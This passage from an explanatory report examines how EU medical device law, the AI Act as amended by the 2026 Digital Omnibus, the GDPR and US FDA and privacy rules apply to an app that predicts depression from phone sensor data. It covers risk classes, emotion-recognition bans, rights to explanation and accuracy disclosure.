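Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. An app that estimates depression for a psychiatrist clearly fits this definition. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A regulator could therefore argue for a higher class if psychiatrists used the app to judge suicide risk.

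An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or higher before it goes on sale. The manufacturer also needs clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, and must keep monitoring the product afterwards.

Software for lifestyle and wellbeing is not a medical device. If the company removed every mention of depression and sold the same model as a "routine tracker", it could avoid the notified body. The wording of an app store page may therefore determine whether anyone outside the company checks the model.

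### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies AI as "high-risk" in two cases. The first is AI in products that need an outside assessment under certain product laws, including the medical device regulation, and this covers the psychiatrist's app. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as exam scoring and emotion recognition.

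Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them by 12 to 16 months through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education |
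| 2 August 2026 | Most general rules, including the right to an explanation in Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk products, including medical devices |

An app that reaches the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. It is unclear how the limit on design changes applies to personalised models, because refitting each patient's model as new data arrive, as the MONDY researchers did, changes the weights but arguably not the design.

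Makers of medical devices could also end up with fewer duties than the AI Act now lists. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that the matching parts of the AI Act need not apply. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further and move medical devices to a section of the Act's product list where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to that section but left medical devices where they were.

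### What the psychiatrist must receive

Article 13 of the AI Act sets out what the developer must tell the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system professionally. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and how the developer measured it, and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups and the data used for training and testing. Article 13 requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", so it does not oblige the developer to choose an interpretable model or attach SHAP values.

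Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The psychiatrist must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (relying too much on a computer's suggestions), disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a clinic could not comply by having a receptionist approve every score.

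Both articles concern what the overseer is able to do, and neither requires the developer or clinic to measure how often overseers catch a wrong result. Yet clinicians in several experiments followed wrong advice even when they were free to reject it. The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level of it.

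### The ban on inferring emotions at a university

The counselling service also faces the Act's ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has an exception for "medical or safety reasons", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

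The wording of the ban does not mention biometric data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind courts, therefore limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data covers physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics, so heart rate should count. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban also covers emotions inferred from keystrokes. It does not cover emotions inferred from written text without biometric data, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*.

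A university could break the ban by inferring sadness from the rhythm of a student's typing, but not by inferring it from the words she typed, even though the words reveal far more about her. Data protection law would still restrict the use of her words. The invented app is a less clear case, because it uses location and screen unlocks, which describe behaviour, and it is uncertain whether a court would call them biometric. Adding heart rate from a watch would make the case for applying the ban much stronger.

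The medical exception is narrow. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), it does not cover general wellbeing, and a system intended to detect depression in an educational institution would remain prohibited. The guidelines also limit therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements. A university psychiatrist could probably use an approved version of the app to treat a student for depression, but a counselling service probably could not invite every first-year student to install a biometric version to find those at risk.

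### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. An app that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device is not on that list, so the psychiatrist's patient cannot use this right.

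The position changes if the app infers emotions from biometric data, because emotion recognition is in Annex III. Even then, Article 86, which has applied since August 2026, probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because it depends on a classification that the Omnibus postponed. Someone who uses the app privately has no deployer to ask, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

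The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to all three uses. It gives extra protection to health data, which can include an estimate of depression computed from ordinary location records. The psychiatrist can process such data to provide care, subject to professional secrecy. A company selling directly to users would normally need their explicit consent. A student's consent is valid only if it is freely given, so a university could not make it a condition of counselling.

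Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. If such a decision uses health data, it generally needs the person's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. A psychiatrist who considers the score alongside an interview is making the decision herself, but a counselling service that automatically gave urgent appointments to the highest scorers might be leaving the decision to the computer. Article 22 could still apply if a counsellor approved every result, because the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

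People affected by such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

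For the depression app, an explanation of this kind could read, "With seven hours of sleep instead of five and a half, your estimated risk would have been 30% instead of 45%." As with varying I-HOPE's Sleep score, this would describe how the model's estimate changes, not how sleeping longer would affect the person's actual risk.

These rights are limited for the psychiatrist's patient, for whom a prediction may matter most. He has no right under Article 86 because the app is not in Annex III, and he may have no right under the GDPR to the logic of the score because a human makes the decision. A person refused a phone contract by a computer has a clearer right to know how the computer reached its result. The patient can still ask for a copy of his data, including the score, and the psychiatrist has ordinary professional duties to discuss his treatment.

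### Whether sensor software can avoid device rules in America

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress has excluded some software that supports clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from equipment that takes measurements for a medical purpose.
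2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The first condition is the main obstacle for passive sensing. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, which includes a glucose monitor's readings over time but not a blood pressure reading at an appointment. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the new wording on this point as more a clarification than a change. The FDA's examples show that some sensor data can still qualify.

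| Software | FDA's classification |
|---|---|
| Uses age and average daily steps to list follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease | Not a device, if it explains its basis |
| Analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings and alerts staff when a patient deteriorates | Device |
| Uses daily heart rate or other wearable output to predict hospitalisation for heart failure | Device |
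| Analyses several wearable signals to detect a heart attack or an episode of narcolepsy | Device |

An app that records location every five minutes to estimate depression is collecting repeated measurements for a medical purpose, so it almost certainly fails the first condition. A developer could try to stay close to the lung disease example by using only average daily steps and suggesting options such as a questionnaire or an earlier appointment. The app could still fail the second condition, which requires well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of each input. Phone unlocks are not an established sign of depression in the way that walking less is an established sign of worsening lung disease, and the audit by Adler and colleagues found that the meaning of phone use varied with age.

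A depression score no longer automatically fails the third condition. Earlier guidance said that a risk score for a specific disease did, but the FDA deleted that statement in 2026, according to the National Law Review. The FDA still considers how urgent a prediction is. It would exempt some software that predicts future cardiovascular events, but not software that predicts one in the next 24 hours. By the same reasoning, software that warns that a patient may attempt suicide tonight would be a device even if it used no sensor data.

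The third condition also depends on who receives the result. A counselling service can qualify because psychologists, nurses and clinical social workers count as health professionals, but a dean or residence adviser does not qualify. Software that advises patients or their families directly is a device unless another exemption applies.

### What independent review means

The fourth condition comes closer to describing what a clinician's screen should contain than anything in the AI Act. For the lung disease software, the FDA expects the developer to state the purpose and intended patients, list the inputs and how the software collects them, and summarise in plain language how the algorithm works and how it was tested. The clinician should see the patient's average steps over time next to those of similar patients. The software should also show limitations such as the number of days without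 data, which MIND's short written statements did not include.

The FDA does not require an interpretable model. Machine learning can qualify as non-device software if the clinician gets enough information about the method, the data and the test results. But a list of reasons alone would not be enough. One example is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The FDA classifies it as a device because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient.

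The FDA also warns that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, and it does not accept that a clinician can independently review a recommendation without enough time. A psychiatrist who reads the score half an hour before an appointment might have enough time, but a crisis worker responding to an alert at night would not.

In American law, transparency mainly helps software qualify for an exemption from device regulation, whereas the AI Act requires it of products that are already regulated. The American incentive to be transparent is weaker for passive-sensing apps, because if the app fails the first condition for exemption on account of its location data, good explanations will not exempt it. FDA reviewers can still ask for similar information before they allow the app onto the market.

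### The wellness route and health privacy

A company selling directly to users might prefer the FDA's policy on low-risk wellness products, *General Wellness* (2026). It gives the example of software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. A product falls outside the policy if the company intends it to screen for, diagnose or monitor a disease, or if it uses diagnostic thresholds, as the invented app does with its PHQ-9 cut-off.

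The company could keep the model and change the message. "Your routine has changed, and talking to a health professional may help" would probably be acceptable, but "Your pattern suggests depression" would not. Because these models are so weak, the second message might frighten someone unnecessarily, so the FDA has a good reason to treat it differently. But the first message is less transparent, because the user cannot tell that a depression model produced it or ask how often that model is wrong. The FDA notes that including a product in the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective.

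The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes two legal positions for wellness products. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease, is not a device by law. Software that refers to living well with anxiety may be a device for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. The agency could reverse that choice without a new law from Congress.

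US health privacy law gives little protection to people who use an app without a clinician. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It covers a psychiatrist's records and usually an app company working for her clinic, but generally not the same company when a person downloads the app on their own. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive privacy promises, and its rules require many health apps to tell users about breaches, which include sharing data without permission. Some states, such as Washington, add consent requirements.

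At most universities, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, rather than HIPAA's privacy rule, governs the campus clinic's records on students. If a counsellor shares a treatment record for a reason other than treatment, for example with a dean, it can become an ordinary education record with weaker confidentiality. A student's depression score could therefore have less protection than a hospital record, even though she might reasonably assume the two were protected equally.

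### No set accuracy and no test of faithfulness

None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for a depression model, on average or for an individual. Article 15 of the AI Act will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare, but it does not specify how to divide the test data. The developers of I-HOPE could therefore declare the 91% from their random split, even though the same type of network did far worse on later records. The FDA is more specific in one example, where it faults software that does not show clinicians whether the development and validation data were independent. But that example concerns generalising to new patients, so a developer could meet it without comparing the model with each patient's own average, the harder test in MONDY.

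Technical standards could fill in such details, since the AI Act presumes that a system complies if it follows an official harmonised standard. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

The rules on explanations are equally open.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | Subject of the explanation |
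|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to clinic | How the system performs and how to interpret its output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Clinic to affected person | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |
| GDPR, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Whoever controls the data to the affected person | The procedure and principles actually applied to that person's data |
| FDA, fourth condition | Developer to clinician | The basis for a recommendation |

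Only the third comes close to requiring faithfulness. An invented rationale would not describe the principles "actually applied", so a patient could challenge it. But the Court did not say how to check whether a rationale was invented. A judge could not tell from the text alone, so someone would have to rerun the model with changed data, as in the test suggested for OAK-Mind.

### Reasons for and against stricter demands

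Officials have recently given more weight to the burden of regulation. The European Union justified the Omnibus by pointing to late standards, unprepared national authorities and compliance demands that were heavier than expected. The FDA's commissioner presented the 2026 changes as a way to reduce regulation and encourage innovation, and the agency made them without first inviting public comment, FDA Law Blog reports. Critics of the previous guidance had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote and held back development, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Covington does not consider the new version a fundamental deregulatory shift.

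Some critics want Europe to loosen its rules further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus bought time but made mostly cosmetic changes. Delay does create a problem for developers, who still have to design products for requirements whose details nobody has settled.

The case for special rules is that ordinary product law was not written for this kind of error. The Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency as risks that the AI Act addresses in addition to product law. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, adds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a prediction, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. Since July 2026, the Omnibus has allowed developers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity,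 to check for bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. They have no duty to check for bias if the system is not high-risk.

A fixed accuracy requirement would be a poor solution. A model accurate enough to prompt a friendly text message may be far too inaccurate to justify a call to the police. Requiring proof of accuracy for each individual before first use would exclude every new patient, because the proof would need months of that patient's ratings. It would also favour large companies that could afford to collect those ratings.

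Disclosure requirements would cost much less. Regulators could ask developers to report the model's error on later records alongside the error from predicting each person's own average, and the number of people for whom the model did worse. Most developers of personalised models already have the data for this. Developers could also test explanations by changing the inputs given as reasons and reporting how often the prediction changed. This would take computing time but no new patients. Companies with weak models would have the most to lose from publishing these figures.
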